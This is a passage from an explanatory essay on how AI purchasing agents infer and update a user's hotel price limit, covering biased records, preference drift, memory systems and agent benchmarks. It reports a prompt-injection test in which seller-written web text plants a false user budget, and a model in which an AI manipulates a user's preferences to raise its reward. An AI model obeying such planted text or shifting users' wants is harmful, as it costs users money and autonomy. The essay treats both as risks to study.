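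A language model's answer can change with how the question is presented, whereas a statistical model gives the same estimate and standard error every time it runs on the same data. Toubia and colleagues cite earlier work in which the labels and order of multiple-choice options affected the answers. An agent that asks only once may not detect that it would estimate a user's limit at $135 under one wording and $150 under another.

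Language models can also be overconfident. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the trained flight assistants in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. The version trained on the exact program's guesses matched the program's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers. Changing the order of the user's past choices did not significantly affect either version.

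However, both versions gave their preferred flight a higher probability than the exact program did. To compare them, the researchers multiplied the differences between the program's scores by four, which raises the probability of choosing the better of two flights from 57% to 77% when their scores differ by 0.3. The better-trained version was less certain in many of the same cases as the program, with a correlation of 0.61 between their levels of uncertainty. But an agent that relied on its stated confidence to decide when to consult the user would still ask too rarely.

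A system can get the benefits of both by having the language model read the history and ordinary code do the calculation. Qiu and colleagues tried a version of this. They asked their models to rate the user's preferences from 1 to 5, then fed the ratings to a separate program that chose the flight. This generally produced better recommendations than asking the models to choose directly. For the hotel guest, a language model could read the emails around each booking and mark the $140 room as paid for by the employer. A few lines of code could then exclude that room and return the interval from $125 to $150 instead of a single budget.

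## Why past choices can misstate what the user wants

If the agent counts the $140 room that the hotel guest's employer paid for, the interval for the guest's limit shrinks from $125–150 to $140–150, and its midpoint rises from $137.50 to $145. The narrower interval looks more reliable, but it is worse because it treats the employer's spending as evidence of what the guest would pay.

The change at the lower end does the most damage, because a cautious agent that stops at the bottom of the interval would now go up to $140 instead of $125. If the guest's limit is $130, they would pay $10 a night more than that. The $140 room cost the guest nothing, so the booking shows only that they would take it for free.

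### Other misleading records

Plenty of other bookings could mislead an agent in similar ways:

| Cause | Example | What the agent might wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| Gift | The guest books a $220 room for their parents' anniversary | They would pay $220 for themselves |
| Shared account | A partner with different tastes makes half the bookings | One person with erratic tastes |
| Emergency | After a cancelled flight, the guest pays $210 for the last room near the airport | They would pay $210 on an ordinary night |
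| Habit | The guest rebooks the same hotel every year without looking at others | They prefer it to everything nearby |
| Inattention | The guest overlooks a $25 fee at checkout | They accepted the full total |
| Default | The site adds breakfast unless the guest unticks a box | Breakfast is worth its price to them |
| Lack of money | The guest takes the cheapest room the week before payday | They don't care about comfort |

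The gift and the emergency are real choices made in unusual situations, so labeling them based on the guest's emails can correct for this. Defaults and inattention are harder to correct for because the guest may never have made a choice.

Defaults can matter even when a lot of money is at stake. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) describes four companies that changed how employees joined their retirement savings plans. When new employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% had joined after six months. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, between 86% and 96% were in the plan. Someone who inferred preferences from these records would conclude that employees hired after the change cared far more about retirement.

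Beshears and colleagues distinguish revealed preferences, which would explain a person's choices, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. They list five conditions that make the two more likely to differ: passive choice, complexity, little personal experience, marketing, and choices between the present and the future.

Present bias can give one person two conflicting sets of preferences. Suppose a chore costs 4 units of effort and brings a benefit of 6 the next day, and someone counts everything in the future at half its value. A week ahead, the chore is worth −2 + 3 = 1, so they plan to do it. On the day, it is worth −4 + 3 = −1, so they put it off. In the same way, a hotel guest could keep meaning to book early and end up with a history of expensive last-minute rooms.

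By these criteria, an agent can trust a record of weekly coffee purchases more than a record of hotel bookings. Most people book hotels only occasionally, and the rates are complicated and heavily marketed.

### Little money or little interest

Lack of money deserves a closer look because it can distort a person's entire history. Suppose a student likes quiet rooms, but a quiet room always costs $30 more than a noisy one. Their utility is

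utility = 1 × (1 if the room is quiet) − 0.05 × price

Quiet is worth 1 / 0.05 = $20 to the user, so they take the noisy room every time. Later they get a well-paid job and each dollar matters less to them, so the price coefficient shrinks from −0.05 to −0.02. Quiet is now worth 1 / 0.02 = $50 to them, even though they like it exactly as much as before.

While the student is poor, an agent that refuses to pay $30 for quiet is serving them well. But storing the pattern as "doesn't mind noise" is a mistake, because an agent with that note wouldn't ask the hotel for a room at the back for the same price, and might trade a quiet room for a late checkout the student cares about less. It would also keep booking noisy rooms after the student got the job.

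Past choices are especially likely to misstate what poor users want. If price decides nearly every choice they make, their records contain very little about what else they like.

### Two explanations for the same purchases

Suppose a booking site charges $15 for breakfast and ticks the box in advance. A guest has bought breakfast on all ten of their trips. Here are three people who would have done that:

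| Guest | Value of breakfast | Habit | Box already ticked | Box empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 | Checks every box | Buys | Buys |
| B | $5 | Never changes a box | Buys | Doesn't buy |
| C | $20 | Never changes a box | Buys | Doesn't buy |

If a hotel offers to drop breakfast and take $10 off the price, the agent should decline for A, who would be $10 worse off, and accept for B, who would be $5 better off. The agent could distinguish A from B by their bookings on a site that leaves the box empty. But B and C behave identically on both sites, whatever breakfast costs, even though the agent should treat them differently.

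Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They divide a person into a reward function, which scores outcomes by how much the person wants them, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions. Even an observer who knew what the person would do in every possible situation could not rule out any reward function, because some planner would turn it into exactly those actions. The proof only needs a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants. Guests B and C choose breakfast with a planner like this.

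Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour favours absurd ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the person. One absurd explanation is that the person wants nothing and just behaves as they do. Another is that they want only to take the exact actions they take. A third is that they want the opposite and get it wrong every time. Each takes hardly more code than a description of the behaviour itself.

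A realistic explanation needs much more detail, such as why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Reversing both the wants and the planner in that explanation produces another that is about as simple and predicts the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give informal arguments that realistic explanations are more complex, but present this as a conjecture.

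This result concerns what is possible in principle, not how often a real agent would go wrong. B and C are both quite ordinary people, unlike a guest who hates every room they book, whom nobody building a hotel agent would take seriously.

### How far modest assumptions help

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. They point out that people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. They hope that a few minimal assumptions, combined with enough data, will let an observer infer the rest.

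One possible assumption is that people choose what they want when nothing is preselected. A site that makes every guest answer yes or no to breakfast at $15 would then separate B, who declines, from C, who accepts. Beshears and colleagues describe an employer that required new employees to decide within 30 days whether to join its retirement plan. About 95% did decide, and the enrolment rate was between the rates under the two defaults. Requiring an answer is useful, but someone who clicks yes just to get past the screen would still look like C.

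Another assumption is that mistakes fade with experience. According to research that Beshears and colleagues cite, new credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and paying a fee makes a person a third less likely to pay it again the next month. If people learn from their mistakes, most of those early fees were mistakes, not a choice to pay $30 for the convenience of paying late. The assumption works well for monthly bills, less well for a guest who books a few rooms a year, and not at all for one who never notices the breakfast charge.

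Sometimes neither assumption holds. A household that saves little might be impatient but forecast its future health costs accurately, or it might be patient but underestimate them. Making the household choose actively wouldn't show which is true, and most people retire too few times to learn from experience. Asking the household how much it expects health care to cost might help distinguish the two explanations.

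Evidence about a person's reasoning can help where more purchase records would not. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand and calls. Only one hand could beat hers, but Bob has been playing as if he has it. She may want the money and think Bob is unlikely to have that hand, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think his confidence means he has it. She calls in both cases, but an observer who could read her reasoning correctly would know which she wanted.

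A shopping agent might find a message in which the guest complains, "I forgot to take breakfast off again." This supports B over C if we assume that people usually mean what they write, which is much safer than assuming that every purchase was deliberate.

### Preferences that conflict within one person

Even a deliberate, fully informed choice may not show what is good for the person who made it. The consistency tests described earlier come from revealed preference theory. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that this theory treats a preference ordering as a formal representation of what someone chooses, whatever their motives.

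In the 1977 essay "Rational Fools", the economist Amartya Sen objected to economists' expectation that a single preference ordering will reflect a person's interests, represent their welfare, summarise their idea of what should be done and describe what they actually choose. Sen asks, "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" in a passage reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006).

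Suppose a guest pays $20 extra to stay at a hotel that treats its staff well, although its rooms are slightly worse than those next door and have smaller bathrooms. The guest chose the hotel because of their view of what is right, but a model given only the rooms' features might infer that they like small bathrooms. An agent using that inference could book them an expensive room with a small bathroom at another hotel.

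Hédoin (2016), in *Sen’s criticism of revealed preference theory and its ‘neo-samuelsonian critique’*, argues that modern versions of revealed preference theory escape part of Sen's criticism, but that the criticism remains relevant outside consumer choice and markets. Booking a hotel is a consumer choice, so the theory may be adequate for predicting which room a guest will take. But an agent that spends the guest's money also needs to know whether the guest wants to make the same choice again, because the guest may regret past choices and not want help repeating them.

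Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, study this conflict with a mathematical model of online platforms. They compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest wants a refill, when the guest hopes someone will take the bowl away. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it would probably have been fine.

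In their model, an impulsive "system 1" and a thoughtful "system 2" share control of a user who is looking through a series of items. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability q. With probability p, system 1 moves on to the next item before system 2 can decide whether to leave. The average number of items the user views is

1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

The first part counts the items that system 2 wanted, and the second counts the extra ones that system 1 viewed on impulse. Suppose each wanted item is worth 3 to the user and every item takes time worth 1:

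| Content | Wanted items | Impulsive items | Total viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| More tempting | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| More worthwhile | 13 | 1 | 14 | 25 |

A platform that measures only how much people view can't tell the last two rows apart. A shopping agent could have the same trouble with a user who orders snacks every night, because the snacks could be a genuine favourite or a habit the user is trying to break.

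Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the person's real ones. This is an assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and some people would say their impulses are part of who they are. The model is also theoretical and doesn't show how common conflicts between the two systems are in shopping.

### Stated prices are biased too

Asking people what they would pay, instead of inferring it from their records, can also mislead, because people tend to overstate their limits when they don't have to pay. Researchers call this hypothetical bias. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) combined 77 studies that compared hypothetical answers with measures involving real money, such as auctions in which the winner had to buy. Hypothetical figures were 21% too high on average, and only 16 of the 115 comparisons showed an understatement.

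If the hotel guest says they would pay $160 and overstates by 21%, their real limit is about $132. Other reviews have found larger gaps. In Kanya (2019), which examined 159 comparisons from 50 papers, the pooled ratio of hypothetical to actual figures was 1.79, which would put the guest's limit at about $89. Because these averages differ so much, an agent can't find one person's true limit by applying a standard discount to their answer. *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) analysed 131 studies to look for the sources of the bias and ways to reduce it.

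How researchers ask also affects how much people overstate what they would pay. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that direct questions produce less overstatement than inferring the amount from choices between hypothetical products. Marketing textbooks often recommend the indirect method, on the grounds that a direct question makes people think too much about price. For everyday goods, Schmidt and Bijmolt's model predicts an overstatement of 9% from direct questions and 19% from indirect ones. For specialty goods, which take more effort to choose, the figures are 28% and 40%. An agent that asks its user to choose between hypothetical rooms may therefore get a worse answer than one that asks for a number.

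These results are the best argument for trusting behaviour. The guest needed to have the money to pay $125, but they could name a price they couldn't afford. Hypothetical bias also affects the evidence on inference. The models in the survey of chocolate buyers were scored against the prices people said they would pay, so a model that reproduced those answers perfectly might still set limits that were too high.

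Purchases and statements can also mislead for different reasons. Beshears and colleagues discuss a company where two-thirds of respondents said they were saving too little. A third of those planned to increase their contributions within two months, but almost none did. An agent that looked only at their contributions would think they were content, while one that looked only at their answers would expect them to save more. An agent would need both to see that they wanted to save more and kept failing to do it.

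### Shoppers who haven't formed a preference

All of this assumes the user has a preference to find. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue in *Beyond expert users* that many shoppers don't have one. Someone buying their first hiking boots may not know that some run narrow, or that tread depth affects where they can safely walk. They can't answer a question about tread depth, and their past purchases don't reveal a preference about it.

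Saracay and colleagues divide product features into three kinds. People can state a preference about "search" features if asked. They need to see examples before deciding about "experience" features, and they need someone to explain "credence" features, such as how two fabrics differ.

To check this, the researchers asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Every participant asked for examples or an explanation at least once. They then stated a preference in 85% of cases where they had asked for examples and 75% where they had asked for an explanation. Some participants couldn't answer straight away even about price. The sample was small and mostly young, and the researchers counted any written answer as a preference, so the study doesn't show whether these new preferences would last or affect what anyone paid.

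The researchers also built COSHOP, a test in which agents help simulated shoppers choose clothes, films or books. It has 100 shoppers for each catalogue, based on real people's purchases, ratings or reading records. Each shopper has a target item but at first knows only a few of the features that matter to them. The agent talks to the shopper for up to five turns and recommends five items, and the shopper picks one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when it received all the shopper's preferences at the start. When it had to help shoppers work out their preferences, they picked the target only 27.6% of the time.

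Saracay and colleagues then gave two of the models each shopper's history. In principle, this could have let the agents infer preferences without asking. Instead, the shoppers picked the target less often in every case:

| Catalogue | gpt-oss-120b, without and with history | GPT-4.1 mini, without and with history |
|---|---|---|
| Clothes | 26%, 18% | 42%, 34% |
| Films | 23%, 16% | 46%, 24% |
| Books | 8%, 6% | 20%, 14% |

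Most of these drops are individually small enough to be chance, but GPT-4.1 mini's drop on films is not. Shoppers also became aware of fewer of their own preferences when the agent had their history, with the share falling from 54% to 37% for GPT-4.1 mini on clothes. Perhaps the agents relied on the records and did less to show shoppers what was available. Fuller product descriptions helped much more, raising GPT-4.1 mini's average success rate from 36% to 46%. Both models are well behind the best models of late 2026, which may make better use of a history.

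COSHOP also depends on the kind of inference its designers criticise. It treats the last item a person bought, or one they recently read or rated highly, as what they wanted. It also turns prices paid into budgets, so a shopper whose target cost $15.93 asks for something at $20 or less, although the real buyer might have been willing to pay $40. The test is therefore better evidence of how well products can be found than of how well price limits can be inferred.

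The argument still applies to the hotel guest's limit. They may have declined the $150 room without knowing that it faced a courtyard and that the $125 room faced a tram line. If the agent explains the difference, the guest may decide that the quieter room is worth $155. They didn't have that limit when they made any of the recorded choices.

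## How preferences change and how an agent can keep up

Suppose the hotel guest's agent has avoided all of these mistakes, and its interval of $125 to $150 was correct on the day of the last record. When the guest needs another room a year later, preference drift may have made the interval wrong. "Drift" covers several different changes, and the agent can correct old prices for only some of them.

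| What has changed | Example | What the agent can do with the old prices |
|---|---|---|
| Prices in general | Prices and wages have both risen by 4% | Raise them by 4% |
| Outside option | The cheap hotel next door has closed | Recalculate the limit, if it stored what the alternatives cost |
| Income | The guest now works part-time | Lower the limit, though the records don't show by how much |
| Context | The guest is bringing a baby | Use records of similar trips, if there are any |
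| Tastes | The guest has become a light sleeper | Very little until it has new evidence |

Inflation is the easiest of these to correct for. If the records are two years old and prices and wages rose by 4% each year, the agent multiplies both ends of the interval by 1.04², which gives about $135 to $162. It should use a general price index, because if only hotel rates have gone up, a room is worth no more to the guest than before, although their reservation price may still rise because the alternatives cost more. If the guest's pay hasn't kept up with prices, the correction is too large.

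When the context changes, the old estimate can still be right for the old context. A guest who pays $180 for a suite when travelling with a baby may go back to $140 rooms when travelling alone, so the agent should keep both figures. Agents also tend to apply old preferences where they don't belong. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models memories of traits such as cost-consciousness or impatience, then set them professional tasks where those traits were irrelevant. The models chose worse settings for their software tools at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 when the memories were neutral. Neither warnings in the prompt nor relevance filters fully solved the problem.

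### How stable people's limits are

How quickly an agent should distrust an old estimate depends on how much people really change. van der Pol, Watson and Boyers (2024), in *Stability of Willingness to Pay*, asked 909 British dental patients for the most they would pay to have their teeth cleaned. The patients picked an amount between £0 and £75 from a card, and did so again one, two and three years later. The average stayed close to £20 throughout, but individual answers moved a lot:

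| Compared with the patient's first answer | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount | 43% | 40% | 38% |
| One step higher or lower on the card | 30% | 30% | 32% |
| Two or more steps higher or lower | 28% | 30% | 29% |

Only 16% of patients gave the same answer all four times, but the answers had changed almost as much after one year as after three. If people's limits had been moving steadily in one direction, the differences should have kept growing. Much of the variation is therefore probably imprecision, which would show up however soon the researchers asked again.

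Other surveys fit this reading. In *Validity of Willingness to Pay Measures under Preference Uncertainty*, Germans said what they would pay to avoid a controversial climate technology, and their answers had a correlation of 0.42 after a month and 0.45 after a year. The two surveys worded the question differently, so the comparison is loose. In *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care*, only 14 of 42 people named exactly the same amount when asked twice. All these figures come from answers to hypothetical questions, which might vary more than real purchases do. Inflation was also low during the dental study, at around 1.4% a year.

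Purchase records show more directly how consistently people choose brands. *Identification of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2021) uses the ketchup purchases of 996 households in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, over 123 weeks in the 1980s. Del Monte had 12% of the market, but a household that had just bought it had about a 34% chance of buying it the next time. Heinz had 66% of the market, and the chance of a repeat purchase was about 78%. *Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models* (2026) also finds strong persistence in 47,933 soft drink purchases by 8,100 households in 2019.

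This persistence could come from lasting tastes, habit or both. Suppose a guest's usual hotel closes for three months and they stay somewhere else. A guest who prefers the first hotel will go back when it reopens, while a guest who booked it out of habit may now be in the habit of booking the second. An agent that sees only the change of hotel can't tell whether to expect the guest to go back.

According to *Dynamic Consumer Demand at Large Scale* (2026), models that ignore habit tend to underestimate price sensitivity. If a guest rebooks the same hotel out of habit while its rate climbs from $110 to $125, the agent may set the price coefficient too close to zero and so overvalue free cancellation.

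### Forgetting old records

The simplest way to keep up is to use only records from a moving window, such as the last nine months. This works well for weekly groceries, but when records are sparse, it can remove all the evidence for an upper or lower bound on the user's limit. If the guest booked at $125 ten months ago and refused $150 seven months ago, a nine-month window drops the booking, and the agent can infer only that the guest's limit is below $150.

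Discounting is more gradual. The agent keeps every record but gives it a weight that shrinks with age, such as

weight = exp(−γ × age in days)

In the model with a varying limit, the agent multiplies the logarithm of each record's probability by this weight, then adds the results. The weighting doesn't help if the agent assumes one fixed limit, because each record is then either possible or impossible, and reducing its weight doesn't change that.

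*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026), a memory system for personal assistants, uses three base values of γ, the daily decay rate: 0.01 for lasting preferences, 0.1 for preferences tied to a setting or project, and 0.5 for passing goals. Unless something confirms a preference, confidence in it halves after about 69 days, 7 days and 1.4 days respectively. When the system learned these rates instead, they converged towards a single value and the system followed fewer genuine changes in preference. Separate rates are a good idea for a hotel agent too, but these suit an assistant that talks to its user all the time. Even the slowest rate would leave a year-old booking with under 3% of its original weight, far too little for someone who books four rooms a year.

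### Detecting a change

If the agent uses a sliding window or gives older records less weight, it phases out old records at the same rate whether or not the user's preferences have changed. With change detection, the agent keeps its estimate until a new record looks too unlikely under that estimate.

Suppose the agent believes the guest's limit varies around $137.50 with a standard deviation of $10, and that there is a 10% chance that the guest has changed since the last record. If they have, it treats any average from $100 to $200 as equally likely and, for simplicity, ignores the variation around it. The guest then books a $150 room with their own money. The old estimate gives this a probability of about 11%, while a changed guest would do it half the time. By Bayes' rule,

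chance of a change = (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.106) ≈ 34%

One such booking isn't enough to discard the old estimate. A booking at $170 would raise the chance of a change to about 98%. But this calculation includes only two explanations, and the guest might have paid $170 because their flight was cancelled. The agent should check for causes like that before raising the limit for future trips.

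CAPTURE handles contradictions similarly, using a trained model to choose among six responses. It can keep the old preference, add a new one, restrict the old one to a particular setting, replace it, hold the new claim until there is more evidence, or ask the user. On 480 simulated conversations, it followed 83.5% of real changes and wrongly accepted 8.9% of remarks that weren't changes, such as sarcasm.

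Hossain and colleagues also tested how the assistant responds to false claims that an attacker has planted in documents it reads. In a negotiation, a hotel's web page could contain a sentence such as "this guest now pays up to $180". Planted claims affected 11.5% of the relevant responses, or 24.7% when the attacker adapted to the system. An agent should never take its user's limit from text that the seller could have written.

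### Letting the limit wander

In a random walk model, the limit changes by a small, unpredictable amount each month. The agent doesn't know which way the limit has moved, so its best guess stays the same while its uncertainty grows.

If every value between $125 and $150 is equally likely, the standard deviation is 25/√12, or about $7.2, and the variance is about 52. Suppose each monthly step has a variance of 9, which means a typical move of $3. Variances of independent steps add up, so after m months

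standard deviation = √(52 + 9m)

| Months since the last record | Best guess | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $137.50 | $7.2 |
| 3 | $137.50 | $8.9 |
| 6 | $137.50 | $10.3 |
| 12 | $137.50 | $12.7 |

After a year, there is about a 16% chance that the limit has fallen below $125, a price that looked safe on the day of the last record. An agent that stops one standard deviation below its best guess would have gone as high as about $130 that day but would now stop at about $125.

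A new record reduces the uncertainty again. If the guest now books a room at $140 with their own money, and we treat the year-old estimate as a bell curve, the best guess rises to about $149 and the standard deviation falls back to about $7.2. An agent that had kept its interval at $125 to $150 would instead narrow it to $140 to $150, and no value in that range could explain a later booking at $155.

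The variance of 9 is an assumption, and an agent would have to estimate it from how much the preferences of its user or similar people change. The dental answers also suggest that uncertainty shouldn't grow forever. One alternative is to assume that the limit moves a tenth of the way back to the user's usual level each month. The variance added by the steps then levels off at about 47, instead of reaching 108 after one year and 216 after two.

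### News that makes a memory out of date

These methods all adjust their estimates as time passes or as the user makes new purchases. Sometimes a user says something that makes an old estimate wrong without mentioning the preference that changed. If the guest tells their assistant that they have lost their job, they are unlikely to add that the most they will pay for a hotel is now lower.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models notice when a new fact makes an old one outdated. For example, if a user who cycles to work mentions months later that they have broken a leg, the assistant should stop planning bicycle commutes. The best general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% of 1,200 questions right. When the new fact concerned the same subject as the old one, the model recognised the outdated memory 92% of the time if asked about it directly, but only 30% of the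 time if the question was worded as though the old fact still held. A hotel guest would be making the second kind of request by asking for "a room at my usual budget" the week after losing their job.

As soon as new information arrives, the researchers' own memory system selects which old memories to retire. It raised the score of a much weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, from 8.7% to 68%. However, it did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro when the question contained no hint of the old fact, as when a user asks for a commuting plan. Newer models may have narrowed these gaps.

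Better record-keeping seems to help elsewhere too. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) stores each preference with its evidence, the situations it applies to and its current status, and it did better than other memory systems on two tests. One of them, *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), includes a user whose taste in food changes over time. An agent that kept revising a summary, removing spicy food and pork and adding Cantonese food, served this user better than one that searched the old records. The hotel agent's note could similarly read "$125 to $150, own money, travelling alone, last evidence a year ago".

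### Asking, acting and correcting

Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, combine questions with corrections in a method called PAHF. For each task, the agent goes through three steps:

1. It searches its notes about the user. If the request is ambiguous and the notes don't settle it, it asks a question and saves the answer.
2. It acts on the request, its notes and any answer.
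3. If the user says the result was wrong, it revises the relevant note or adds a new one.

In one example, an agent asks Kate what she likes to drink, and she says Coke. Later it brings her a Coke when she is sleepy, and she says she prefers tea at those times. When it next brings tea, she says she has switched to coffee. Relying on the agent to ask beforehand would have prevented neither mistake, because it had a clear note each time and saw no reason to ask.

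Liang and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose an agent always has a clear note to follow, and the user's preferences change once, at a random time during T tasks. An agent that never learns from corrections behaves the same way whenever the change happens, so it can match both the old preference before the change and the new one after it only by luck. With two possible actions, it makes at least about T/4 mistakes on average, so its errors grow in proportion to the number of tasks. An agent that updates after its first error makes at most one mistake per change.

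Questions deal with the remaining tasks, in which the agent knows that it doesn't know. If a fraction g of tasks are ambiguous and the agent asks k well-chosen questions on each, with m possible answers per question, the total number of mistakes is on the order of

K + g × T / mᵏ

For 100 tasks with two changes and 20 ambiguous requests, with one four-way question for each request, this comes to 2 + 20/4 = 7. Without corrections, a single change could cause about 25. The proof assumes that users answer truthfully and that each correction reveals the right action, but real users are less reliable.

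The researchers tested the method on 20 simulated shoppers, each with 45 tasks per phase. In each task, the agent could choose one of three products or buy nothing. It first learned a shopper's preferences from scratch and took a test without feedback. The researchers then reshuffled the shopper's preferences, let the agent learn again and gave it another test.

| Agent | Success before the change | Success after the change and relearning |
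|---|---|---|
| No memory | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Asks but takes no corrections | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Takes corrections but doesn't ask | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| PAHF, which does both | 41.3% | 70.3% |

The agents with memory did better after the change. The second test was probably no easier, since the agent without memory didn't improve. But the agents with memory had by then gone through a second round of learning with the same products, which may explain much of their gain. The table therefore shows how well agents did after relearning, not right after the change. In a separate test with household robot tasks, the agent that only asked questions fell from 54.1% to 35.7% after the change, below the 44.8% of an agent with no memory.

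Making only one mistake each time a preference changes is a good result for an agent that fetches drinks, but when an agent is buying something, that one mistake may cost the user money. If a guest's limit has dropped by $20 a night and the agent books three non-refundable nights at the old limit, the guest has overpaid by $60 before they can object. The agent can avoid this by showing the guest the final price before paying, or by booking rooms with free cancellation until it has recent evidence of the guest's limit.

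Guests also mostly correct the agent for paying too much, because they see the bill. If the agent turns down a $135 room that the guest would have taken, the bill doesn't show it. An agent that learns only from complaints could therefore keep too low a limit for years. PAHF's shopping test doesn't address this, since its simulated shoppers cared about features such as a television's screen type, not about price limits.

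### Preferences that change during a purchase

A user can also change their mind within a single conversation. *ACCORD* (2026) tests agents on shopping and travel tasks with four kinds of preference: those the user doesn't mention, those they can be flexible about, those no available option can satisfy, and those that occur to them only when the agent mentions a relevant feature. In one travel task, the user wants a hotel for under $300 a night but will accept one for under $400 if necessary. An agent that stored $300 as this user's reservation price would underestimate it by $100.

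Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the five models tested, satisfied every preference in at most 29% of shopping tasks and 21% of travel tasks. The models generally dealt well with preferences that shoppers hadn't mentioned or were flexible about. They did worst on preferences that arose only during the conversation, averaging between 0.09 and 0.30 out of 1 in the shopping tasks. Claude sent the shopper only two to four messages on average, although a shopping task involved about five preferences. Telling the models to consider their uncertainty before each step made no consistent difference.

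All five models are at least a year old, and the shoppers were simulated. Still, better records alone wouldn't have revealed the preferences that arose during the conversation, just as they wouldn't for someone buying their first hiking boots. The agent has to mention features the user hasn't asked about, then treat the user's response as more current than its notes.

### When the agent's own purchases become evidence

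Once an agent buys things by itself, its purchases are added to the user's purchase history. If the agent later treats them as the user's choices, it can confirm its own estimate of the user's preferences.

Suppose the guest's real limit is $130, but the agent has counted the employer's $140 room and will pay up to $145, the midpoint of $140 to $150. It books a room at $144, and the guest, who is busy, doesn't complain. The agent records a purchase at $144, which narrows the interval to $144 to $150. It pays $146 for the next room, and the interval becomes $146 to $150. The guest has overpaid by $14 a night on one trip and $16 a night on the other. The agent's estimate looks more precise, even though the guest chose neither room.

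The same thing can happen in the other direction. If the guest's real limit is $145 and the agent never pays more than $125, it will turn down a room at $135. If the agent records this as the guest's refusal, it will conclude that the guest's limit is between $125 and $135.

Zhang and colleagues trained their shopping agent on purchases from sessions with agents that were already in use. Shoppers are less likely to buy what an agent doesn't show them, so earlier recommendations can influence what later versions learn. There seem to be no published measurements of how often this happens with purchasing agents.

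An agent can fix this by labeling every record with who made the decision. It can then use the prices the user chose and exclude those it accepted or refused on its own. In the example, this removes both new bookings, and once the agent also excludes the employer's room, the interval returns to $125 to $150. A purchase that the user approved counts as a floor if they looked at the price, but is weak evidence if they tapped the button reflexively.

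If the agent excludes its own purchases, it may have only old choices by the user to learn from. In the random walk model, its estimate then becomes less certain every month, however many rooms it books. To refresh the estimate, the agent could let the user choose from a few rooms at different prices on, say, every fifth trip.

### When the agent changes the user

In the previous example, only the agent's beliefs changed, but an agent can also change what its user wants. Suppose it books quiet rooms at $145 for a guest who would originally have paid at most $130 for one. After a year, the guest has got used to quiet and would pay $150. The bookings were too expensive by the guest's old preferences but good value by the new ones.

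*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) presents a mathematical model in which a person's reward function can change in response to what an AI system does. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first exposure scores −100 by his current preferences. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each further exposure scores +100. A system that maximises Bob's total score, judging each step by his preferences at the time, will therefore convert him if it plans three or more steps ahead.

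Sticking to the person's original preferences can cause what Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in", in which the system keeps someone as they were when it first learned about them, even if they would otherwise have changed their mind. Retraining the system on newer preferences may not help, because a person it has already influenced may ask for more of the same. A hotel agent that only shows a guest rooms under $130 could cause lock-in without anyone intending it, since the guest would never find out whether they liked the better ones.

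Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find flaws in all of them. Judging everything by the person's final preferences leaves a system free to manipulate them. Planning only one step ahead prevents some slow manipulation but still rewards clickbait, which pleases users immediately and disappoints them later. The most cautious objective allows only behaviour that every version of the person would find at least as good as having no system, and in several of their examples this means doing nothing. The examples are deliberately simple, and they show that each objective can fail but not that it often would.

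The cautious objective is more practical for negotiation than for most other agent tasks. An agent can get the same room for $10 less without asking, because that is an improvement by both the guest's old preferences and their new ones. It should let the guest decide whether to pay $15 more for a better room, since that is an improvement only by the new preferences.

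## What a wrong or exposed limit costs and when a question is worth asking

Suppose the hotel guest would pay up to $138 for tonight's room, but the agent has to estimate that limit. If the agent estimates $145 and the hotel's final price is $143, the guest pays $5 more than their limit. If the agent estimates $130 and the final price is $133, it turns down a room the guest would have taken, which also leaves them $5 worse off. In both cases, the loss is the difference between the final price and the guest's true limit.

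The bill shows an overpayment but not the offers the agent turned down, so the agent should keep a list of those offers and show it to the guest now and then. A guest who sees three refused offers at around $133 can tell the agent that the limit is too low.

Haggling makes a high limit more expensive, because many agents concede towards their limit. Suppose both sides use Kasbah's linear schedule. The hotel starts at $160 and falls towards $100, while the guest's agent starts at $110 and rises towards its limit. They meet at $122.50 if that limit is $130, and at about $128 if it is $145. The guest would have accepted either price, but pays almost $6 more with the higher limit. A limit that is too low can save the guest money if it still leaves room for a deal.

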